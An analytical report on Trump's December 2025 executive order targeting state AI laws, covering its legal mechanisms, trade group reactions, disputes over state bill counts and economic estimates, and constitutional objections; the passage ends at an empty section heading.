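# Trade group reactions to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

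## What the order does and how it came about

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, to deny some federal money to states that have such laws, and to draft a national law that would replace many of them. Trade groups, which companies pay to represent their shared interests to government and the public, mostly welcomed it. State officials, consumer and AI safety advocates and some Republicans attacked it. Much of their disagreement is about how far the order reaches, which early descriptions often overstated. Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025), a summary on the legal site Lawfare, appeared under a line about an order "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules, which no executive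 order can do.

### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into two kinds. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. In implied preemption, judges infer from the structure and purpose of federal law that it displaces state law. They may do so because federal rules already cover the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In both kinds, the Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone". Congress can also set a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force, which is called floor preemption.

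*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), written while the order was still a draft, explained that a president can use an executive order to announce goals and instruct federal officials, but generally cannot preempt state law alone. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. Otherwise, displacing a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws remain enforceable until one of these things happens. Consistent with these limits, each of the order's working sections instructs a federal official, not a state.

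### From the moratorium to the order

Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025. The first attempt was a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives put into Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate rules keep mainly non-budgetary provisions out of such bills. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, senators led by Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. States would have to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), which pays for internet access. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium.

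Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including child safety laws and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported that Cruz voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz and others had backed a version of it days earlier, but it shows that hardly any senator would defend the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed.

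The second attempt came in November, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a drive to put preemption into the annual defense bill (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025). Trump posted on social media on 18 November that state overregulation threatened AI investment. A day later his administration circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" (Hendrix, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, 2025). Hashim (2025) published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* and noted that its passage on interstate commerce closely resembled an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made in September.

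The White House then apparently paused the draft, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) took the remark as a sign that the effort had failed. MeriTalk reported that the compromise bill left preemption out despite Trump's support for it. Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz and Sacks beside him. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (2025), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn called the order a "small-beer simulacrum" of the moratorium. The description is harsh, but the order was indeed a lesser measure, because it was what the administration could do without Congress.

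### Three complaints, and the Colorado law

Trump gives his reasons for the order in section 1, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full. He says state-by-state regulation creates a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The trade groups often use the word "patchwork" too. He also says that state laws increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

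The administration relied on a count of bills to show the scale of the patchwork. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, reports that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000. According to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025), Sacks said at the signing that just over 100 had become law, which is the more useful figure because only enacted laws are binding. Even so, it is a poor measure of the burden on a company, because the laws vary widely in weight and purpose.

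The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's. Trump writes that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may push models into giving "false results", because an accurate result could count as a "differential treatment or impact" on some protected group. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as an *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, but Trump's quotation omits "unlawful". The act applies to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers of these systems and the businesses that use them must take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Businesses must also complete an impact assessment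 at least once a year and tell people when such a system is being used to help decide their case. A developer who learns that a system has probably caused discrimination must report the risk to the state attorney general within 90 days.

None of these duties dictates a particular output or requires a company to seek approval, although at the signing Trump spoke of "50 different approvals from 50 different states". His charge still has some basis, because an employer whose software consistently ranks one group of applicants lower might well adjust the rankings to show reasonable care. Whether the adjusted ranking is "false" depends on whether the original was accurate, which the order assumes.

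### The instructions and their deadlines

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Section 2 states that policy as sustaining American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The Task Force chooses its targets by whether they conflict with the policy, but it needs a legal ground to win a case. Section 3 lists three: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment.

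Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy, and laws to refer to the Task Force. It must at least cover laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order does not define "onerous".

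Section 5 required Commerce to issue a notice within the same 90 days making states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after network building. Congress gave BEAD $42.45 billion in 2021, and Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of it will end up as non-deployment funds. The idea came from the Senate moratorium, whose final drafts put BEAD money at risk only for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funding. The order's threat is wider because it applies to any state with a listed law.

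A second part of section 5 has no deadline and could involve far more money. All federal agencies must review their discretionary grants, meaning those not awarded automatically under a program such as Medicaid, and determine whether they may attach conditions on AI laws. To receive a grant with these conditions, a state would have to refrain from passing a conflicting law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. The federal government gives states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary, according to Bullock. Agencies might not be able to lawfully withhold all of the discretionary money over an AI law.

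Sections 6 and 7 assign tasks to the heads of two independent regulators. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone and broadcast services, must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal standard for what companies report and disclose about their AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws. He has 90 days to open the proceeding, starting when Commerce publishes its list, so a late list delays the FCC's deadline too. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement on when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

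Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) illustrates the reasoning behind the FTC statement with a hiring example. A model recommends the best candidate for a job, and the company adjusts the recommendation to comply with a state's discrimination law. Under the order's theory, the unadjusted recommendation was the truthful one, so the adjustment deceives the customer. The state law would then require what federal law forbids, which is the classic case for implied preemption. But a policy statement lacks the force of law, and a court would still have to accept each step of the argument.

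Section 8 directs Sacks and the president's science adviser to write a legislative recommendation, with no deadline, for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. This is the only measure in the order that could lead to broad preemption, but it requires the approval of Congress, which had just refused such preemption twice. Among the agencies that were given deadlines, only the Justice Department had met its own by June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). It established a Task Force on 9 January.

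### What changed from the draft

*As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*, from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, says the final order mirrors the November draft apart from the new exemptions. That is a fair description of the order's mechanisms, since the wording of the FCC and FTC sections barely changed. A comparison with *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription of the draft that a LessWrong user made with ChatGPT and checked quickly, shows other edits, mostly to the tone and the choice of targets.

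| Passage | Draft, 19 November | Final, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| State laws criticized by name | California's disclosure law and Colorado's law | Colorado's law only |
| The charge of bias | Colorado may force models to "embed DEI in their programming" | State laws require companies to "embed ideological bias within models" |
| Supporters of state laws | Proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | No mention |
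| Task Force targets | "State AI laws" | State AI laws "inconsistent with the policy" of the order |
| Commerce evaluation | Laws that conflict with the policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict; may also list laws that promote innovation |
| Review of other grants | Agencies take "immediate steps" | Agencies "assess" their programs |
| Exemptions from the recommendation to Congress | None | Child safety, data centers, state procurement, other topics |

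California gained only a limited benefit from its removal. The Commerce evaluation must still examine compelled disclosure, the FCC proceeding concerns the same subject, and the fact sheet issued with the order still named California alongside Colorado.

The order's exemptions are easy to misread because they limit only its recommendation to Congress. Under section 8(b), the recommendation can't propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (except for generally applicable permitting reforms), on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". Gibson Dunn attributes the exemptions to pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. Section 8(b) doesn't stop the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one and putting the state's broadband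 money at risk.

Pfefferkorn agrees on the text but expects the exemptions to guide how officials apply the other sections, because she thinks suing states over child protection would be politically ruinous and the agencies have too few staff to fight every state AI law. Sacks also suggested this at the signing, saying of children's safety that "we're not pushing back on that". Her prediction is sensible for child safety, but officials could change their minds without amending the order.

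### A state with a law like Colorado's

Suppose a state has such a law in force and an employer there uses software to rank job applicants. The Task Force can sue the state, or support a company that sues, and ask a judge to block enforcement. If the judge refuses, the employer's duties do not change. Commerce can list the law as onerous, which also leaves the employer's duties unchanged but makes the state ineligible for non-deployment funds under the BEAD notice. The state must then repeal the law, give up the money or sue for it. If another agency attaches a condition to a grant, the state can keep the law on the books and still receive the grant by promising not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

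If the FCC had the authority to adopt a standard and did so, the standard might displace the law's reporting rules, but probably not its duty to take care against discrimination. An FTC statement would give the employer an argument in court and a reason to worry about adjusting its rankings, but it would not excuse the employer from the state law. Only an act of Congress could override that law and similar laws in other states all at once, and the exemptions for child safety, data centers and procurement would not protect a law on private hiring.

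Meanwhile the employer has to comply, as Gibson Dunn told its clients four days after the signing. Colorado's law was not yet in force then, because the legislature had postponed it to 30 June 2026, and it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement of the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the part Trump had attacked.

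## What the trade groups said in December 2025

Most of the trade groups responded on the night of the signing or the next day, usually in a few sentences. Nearly all praised Trump for taking on the patchwork of state AI laws, and most wanted Congress to pass a law next. None of the groups below specifically endorsed the order's lawsuits or funding conditions in their published remarks.

### The statements

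NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, gave the warmest response. In *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, published on 11 December, NetChoice policy director Patrick Hedger applauded the order and was "particularly encouraged" by its focus on the First Amendment, which the order invokes against state disclosure rules. He offered NetChoice's help in defending the amendment. The offer is serious because NetChoice often sues states over internet laws on free speech grounds.

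NetChoice also overstated the order in two ways. It wrote that the order "would preempt" burdensome state rules and tasks the FCC with "developing transparency rules", when the FCC only has to consider adopting them. NetChoice presented such rules as good for consumers and innovation. But the First Amendment binds federal agencies as well as states, so a federal disclosure rule could face the same objection as the state laws.

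The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents businesses of all kinds, was more measured. On 11 December, Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at its technology center, commended Trump "for working to address" the patchwork of state laws. He also called it "essential that Congress act" to make a national policy permanent, which suggests he did not expect the order alone to give companies lasting rules.

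Linda Moore, the president of TechNet, a network of technology executives, called the order "an important step" and said that Congress also needed to act. She added that states "will still play a vital role" but did not specify the role. This commits TechNet to little, because even a broad preemption law would probably let states enforce their general consumer protection laws. Moore referred to the order as "Eliminating State Law Obstructing National AI Policy", which is almost the title of the leaked draft, so TechNet may have prepared its response before it saw the final text.

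Jason Oxman heads the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) quotes one sentence from him, in which he offered to help the administration and Congress prepare the legislative recommendation, the least contentious part of the order. Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents consumer electronics and other technology companies, praised the focus on a national approach. According to a summary of his statement, *CTA CEO Gary Shapiro*, he argued that only the federal government can set consistent guardrails for the whole country.

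Groups outside the technology industry reacted in much the same way. On the night of the signing, Jay Timmons, president of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), supported the administration's approach and asked Congress to write it into law, according to NAM's *Trump Limits States’ Powers on AI*. He called the approach "risk-based", although the order sorts state laws by how burdensome they are and does not rank uses of AI by risk. Karen Kerrigan of the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council (SBE Council), an advocacy group for small firms, called the order "an appropriate response to unwarranted regulatory activism", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council Supports Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The Security Industry Association, which represents security companies, praised the order in an email to Governing.

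ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology companies, came closest to criticizing the order. Its president, Morgan Reed, said on 12 December that "a lengthy court fight" over the order's constitutionality would be no better than a patchwork of state laws. He noted that the order directs the administration to work with Congress, but he praised none of its provisions. He urged Congress to pass a national framework quickly.

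As evidence, Reed said small technology companies in Europe wait six to nine months for the latest tools because the European Union's AI law is vague and too broad. But that is a single law for the whole EU. If it did cause the delays, they are a warning about badly drafted uniform rules and little evidence about the effects of 50 different state laws.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Neither CCIA nor Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, appears to have published a statement on the order in December 2025, so their reactions that month are unknown. CCIA had called on Congress to preempt state AI laws two weeks before the signing, but it may not have supported the order's use of lawsuits and funding threats.

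| Group and speaker | What the speaker praised | Lawsuits or funding conditions | Action by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice (Hedger) | The order; its First Amendment focus | Neither mentioned, but offers help on the First Amendment | Wants to work with Congress on national standards |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw) | Trump's work on the patchwork | Neither mentioned | "Essential" |
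| TechNet (Moore) | The order as a step toward consistent rules | Neither mentioned | Necessary |
| ITI (Oxman), one sentence | The planned recommendation to Congress | Neither mentioned | Offers to help prepare the recommendation |
| CTA (Shapiro), in summary | The national approach | Neither mentioned | Wants a single federal standard |
| NAM (Timmons) | The administration's approach | Neither mentioned | Asks Congress to codify the approach |
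| SBE Council (Kerrigan) | The order as a response to the states | Neither mentioned | Supports a federal framework |
| ACT (Reed) | None of its provisions | Warns of a long court fight | Wants Congress to act quickly |

Short press statements often skip details, so silence about the lawsuits and the broadband money does not prove disapproval. But these are the order's main ways to pressure the states, and a group that was pleased with them could have said so in a few words, as NetChoice did about the First Amendment. The groups may have been cautious because they also lobby state governments, which would remember who had praised the loss of their federal money. They may also have doubted that the lawsuits would succeed. Their statements are evidence of support for a national standard and for presidential pressure on Congress, but much weaker evidence of support for the methods Trump chose.

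### The AI companies and sympathetic think tanks

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the news report *Trump signs order to block states from enforcing own AI rules*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as the culmination of months of lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz and by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google.

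In *CEOs usually favor less regulation*, Brady (2025) wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Marc Andreessen praised the move, though she quoted neither. The seven business leaders she interviewed anonymously had more mixed views. They disliked the patchwork of state laws, but they all thought Trump could not override the states alone, and they wanted Congress to act. One told her, "I'd rather have some regulation than no regulation." Seven people cannot represent American business, but their doubts about the order's legality usefully supplement the public statements, in which only Reed raised the subject.

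Some think tanks, which are not trade groups, defended the order's methods more openly. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* backed the AI Litigation Task Force by name and suggested it could find targets in the public comments the Justice Department had collected that summer on state laws that harm the national economy. R Street, which favors free markets, also warned federal agencies not to use the order to expand their powers without authority from Congress. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation that it was "prudent and justified" for the administration to step in, because the order "raises the cost of federal inaction". He conceded that executive action alone cannot resolve the problem. He also praised the order for drawing "clear lanes" for the states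 by exempting child safety and state procurement, but those exemptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics told Route Fifty that states should keep their traditional powers over fraud, privacy and consumer protection, though he considered 50 sets of technical rules "self-sabotage".

### How large the patchwork was

Several groups cited the number of state AI bills. Moore said that states had introduced "more than 1,000" in 2025, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Shapiro cited over 1,200 bills and more than 100 new laws. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, gave exact totals in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), published on 28 November: 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted, with at least one new law in 40 states. About 88% of the bills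 CCIA counted had not become law and so imposed no requirements.

Wagener used a list from the National Conference of State Legislatures last updated on 10 July, before California's governor had acted on that year's most important AI bills. His table credits California with only three new laws. Texas had 12, and Utah and North Dakota had 10 each, which is evidence against the idea that Democratic states created most of the patchwork.

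The totals are sound as counts of bills that mention AI, but most of those bills do not regulate AI companies. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, reports almost the same totals as CCIA in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), with 1,136 bills and 136 laws. Its count includes bills that set up study committees, fund AI education, cover self-driving cars or protect a "right to compute". Of the 136 laws, 65 concern deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings of real people) and 19 impose duties only on public bodies. Only 26 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. More than half of these are narrow rules for particular industries, such as health insurance or food delivery, and none is a broad discrimination law like Colorado's.

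Other researchers used different methods and also found that a small share of the bills would regulate companies:

- Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect private AI development or use, of which 20 had passed their legislatures. In the report's supplement, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found that about 70% of the bills on the national list set no obligation for industry.
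- University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) found that the most common theme, with 223 bills, was how public bodies buy, use and oversee AI.
- Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI. He thought that at most 40 or so a year mattered to developers of the most advanced models.
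- Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, put the number of substantive regulations at a few dozen, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), which disputes the industry's claims about state laws.

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Hayden (2026) later reviewed 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. He found that 33 of them regulate developers or businesses that use AI, and that only 12 states had passed such a law. He concluded that the states share similar concerns and are not heading in 50 directions. His result is not fully independent of MultiState's, because he drew partly on its data. States can also share a concern while writing incompatible rules about it.

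The low numbers do not prove the states right either, because a single law can affect a company's whole business. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The total is also growing. MultiState counted 99 new AI laws in 2024 and 136 in 2025, and Goodwin (2026) reported that legislatures were considering more than 1,500 bills in 2026.

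MultiState's list includes a good example of the problem the trade groups describe. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including through AI, while Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose what they are and protect users' data. A start-up could therefore sell a therapy chatbot in Utah but not in Illinois. NetChoice, the Chamber, TechNet and ACT gave no such example in their statements. Adler had asked critics of state regulation for this kind of evidence instead of a count of bills.

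The Chamber also has an argument that does not depend on conflicts between state laws. Three weeks before the signing, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the Chamber that a business operating nationwide is "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". R Street made the same point about California. If they are right, such a company follows one set of rules in practice, and the complaint is that voters in one state choose the rules for everyone. That objection is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies must follow 50 different regimes. Both can be true only for different laws, since a company can apply the strictest disclosure rule everywhere but cannot follow a single rule nationwide if one state requires what another forbids.

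### The claim about small firms

Hedger, Crenshaw and Kerrigan all presented small businesses as the main victims of the patchwork. The Chamber's evidence is in Crenshaw and Richards's article, which reported that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. One third would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those of Colorado and California, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. These figures measure worry and intentions. Colorado's law was not yet in force, and most of the firms had little experience of such laws.

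The article also puts the cost of compliance at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California. This figure covers the state's new rules on automated decisions as well as new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, so the AI rules alone must cost less. A Californian firm would bear this cost even if no other state had such rules.

For the wider economy, the Chamber took a study that projected 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado by 2030 and extended its method to the whole country. It estimated that if Colorado's requirements applied nationwide, slower AI investment by small businesses could eliminate 92,000 jobs, and lower productivity could eliminate up to 713,000. Because these estimates assume the same rules in every state, they measure the effect of strict regulation, not the effect of rules that differ between states. A federal law as strict as Colorado's would have the same effect.

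MultiState's list suggests that the burden is uneven. Few of the 26 laws would apply to a shop that uses AI to write advertisements, but a small developer of companion chatbots would have to follow rules in several states. Not all small firms want less regulation. Some of Brady's sources said smaller businesses want rules that restrain the largest technology companies, and one argued that it is "more expensive to set standards in court".

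### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

Wagener estimated in his article that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, the largest figure in the debate. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue. He wrote the article to support preemption in the defense bill, so it concerns an act of Congress, not the executive order.

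The contract savings depend on three steps:

1. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services, such as consulting and accounting, over ten years.
2. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research, and preemption would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3%.
3. Competition would force contractors to pass the whole gain on to the government, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

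Wagener presents the 20% as a hypothetical and offers no evidence for it. The multiplication also works only if an additional 20% of all the contractors' workers start to use AI. If half the workers already used it, a 20% increase in users would add only 10% of the workforce, and the saving would fall by half.

The tax revenue is a bigger problem. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He applied the gain gradually, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so the added tax revenue comes to $561 billion.

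However, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, the 1.5% is the forecast effect of AI as a whole. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which would be correct only if AI added nothing to GDP before 2036 without preemption. But he writes only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. If they delayed a tenth of the gain, the same method would give about $56 billion in revenue. Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four leading forecasts of AI's economic impact, but that does not justify attributing all of AI's benefits to one law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also pointed out that the savings figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

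An earlier version of the estimate shows how much those assumptions matter. In May 2025, when Congress was considering the moratorium, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published by CCIA, put the savings at up to $269 billion. Contract savings made up $65 billion of that, more than in the later estimate, because he assumed AI made workers 25% more productive. Tax revenue made up the other $204 billion, less than in the later estimate, because he counted a flat $120 billion of extra GDP each year instead of a gain that grows. The total more than doubled in six months, and none of the increase came from new evidence about what state laws cost.

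## What states, safety advocates and some Republicans objected to

Critics' main complaints were that much of the order would fail in court, that it endangered state protections before any federal ones existed, that it rewarded the technology industry for its donations, and that it took decisions away from the states. The trade groups answered the complaint about the states' role but said very little about the legal objection.

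### Whether a president can override state laws

John Davisson, litigation director of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), correctly noted that the order does not "identify any legal authority that would allow the Executive to preempt state laws" (EPIC, *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation*, 2025). But the order does not purport to preempt any state law by itself, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. Davisson's objection applies better to Trump, who had promised a "ONE RULE Executive Order" three days before the signing, and to NetChoice, which wrote that the order "would preempt" state rules.

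The order also gives the Justice Department no new power to sue. Any lawsuit must rest on the Constitution or a federal statute, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explained in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). The institute added that nearly all state AI laws are probably sound, partly because the industry's lawyers had not challenged most of them. That inference is weak because some of the most important laws were new or not yet in force, and xAI sued over Colorado's law within months.

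According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a preemption claim can reach a court in four ways. A company can use it as a defense when a state enforces its AI law, or sue the responsible state official beforehand if there is a credible threat of enforcement. Another state can sue if the law directly injures it. The federal government can also sue on its own, as it did against Texas and Iowa over their immigration laws. Courts usually accept that the government has an interest in such cases, but Ropes & Gray thinks they may examine that interest more closely this time because Trump acknowledges in the order that no national AI standard exists yet. That admission also weakens the preemption claim, since it is hard to argue that a state law conflicts with a federal standard that doesn't exist.

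### The interstate commerce argument

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". He said it relied on a "flimsy and overly broad" reading of the Constitution that venture capitalists had invented in the previous six months, according to MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*.

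The reading concerns the clause that gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also implies a limit on state laws. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause because it applies even when Congress has not acted. Its main purpose is to stop states from favoring their own businesses over outside competitors.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court considered a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, wherever the farm is. The law raised costs for farmers in other states, but it applied equally to farmers in California. The Court ruled for California, holding that a state law does not violate the clause merely because it has effects or imposes costs beyond the state's borders. Two lawyers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Jipping and Malcolm (2025),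 argued in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that *Ross* may limit the administration's options because state AI laws generally treat local and outside companies alike.

Supporters of the commerce argument prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone equally still fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court used this test to strike down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Andreessen Horowitz argues that AI safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, burden the whole country and are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature reached a different one. Bullock adds that the Court noted in *Pike*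 that it was not dealing with a safety law.

The argument is stronger than Carson suggested, however. The Court did not abolish the *Pike* test in *Ross*, and four of the nine justices would have let the pork producers try to prove an excessive burden. The administration's argument is also stronger for AI than it was for pork. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rule about training would affect the product everywhere.

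Ropes & Gray expects states to answer that a company need only change what it offers within their borders, which may be easier with AI models than with ordinary internet content. This is a good answer for laws about a chatbot's replies or its notices to users. Few state laws regulate how models are built, where the answer would be a poor one. Bullock notes that large developers already publish the kind of safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, which makes an excessive burden hard to prove.

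The administration may have a stronger case against some laws under the First Amendment. Such a challenge does not require a federal AI law, and a court would not have to weigh costs and benefits across 50 states. Jipping and Malcolm think that laws compelling speech or changes to truthful outputs are open to challenge. But a court would have to examine each disclosure rule separately, so these challenges could not remove the patchwork of state laws all at once.

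The theories behind the order's FTC and FCC sections are weaker. States have always enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's, and Bullock could find no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to override a state consumer or civil rights law. A company that tells its customers it adjusts a model's output can also do so without deceiving anyone. Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called an attempt to stretch the FCC's powers this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

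The trade groups did not defend any of these theories in their December 2025 statements. Only Morgan Reed of ACT brought up the order's constitutionality, and he did so to warn of a long court fight.

### Money that Congress has already granted

The Brennan Center also argued that the administration cannot change funding terms that Congress has set. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and did not mention AI laws, so an agency that adds its own condition may exceed its authority. The condition may also violate the Constitution's Spending Clause, under which courts limit conditions that are coercive or unrelated to a program's purpose. Trump tries to show a connection in section 5 by requiring Commerce to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. Bullock finds the connection implausible because a transparency rule for AI companies has no obvious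 effect on laying cable.

States had recently won a similar case. The Transportation Department had required its grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause by imposing that condition.

Two provisions of the BEAD statute make it harder for states to repeat that success. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the general law against arbitrary agency action, and it told courts to uphold them except for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these rules do not protect a decision the agency had no power to make, but Bullock calls that a narrow exception and concludes that nobody knows who would win. The critics' case on broadband money is therefore less certain than their case on preemption, and the Brennan Center mentions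 neither obstacle.

A state might also give up before any ruling. Bullock thinks the order's funding section is the part most likely to affect state laws, because a delay of several years could discourage a legislature. He cites Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observe that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, whereas California and New York can manage without it. The funding threat would then work best on states that mostly vote Republican.

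### State protections with no federal replacement

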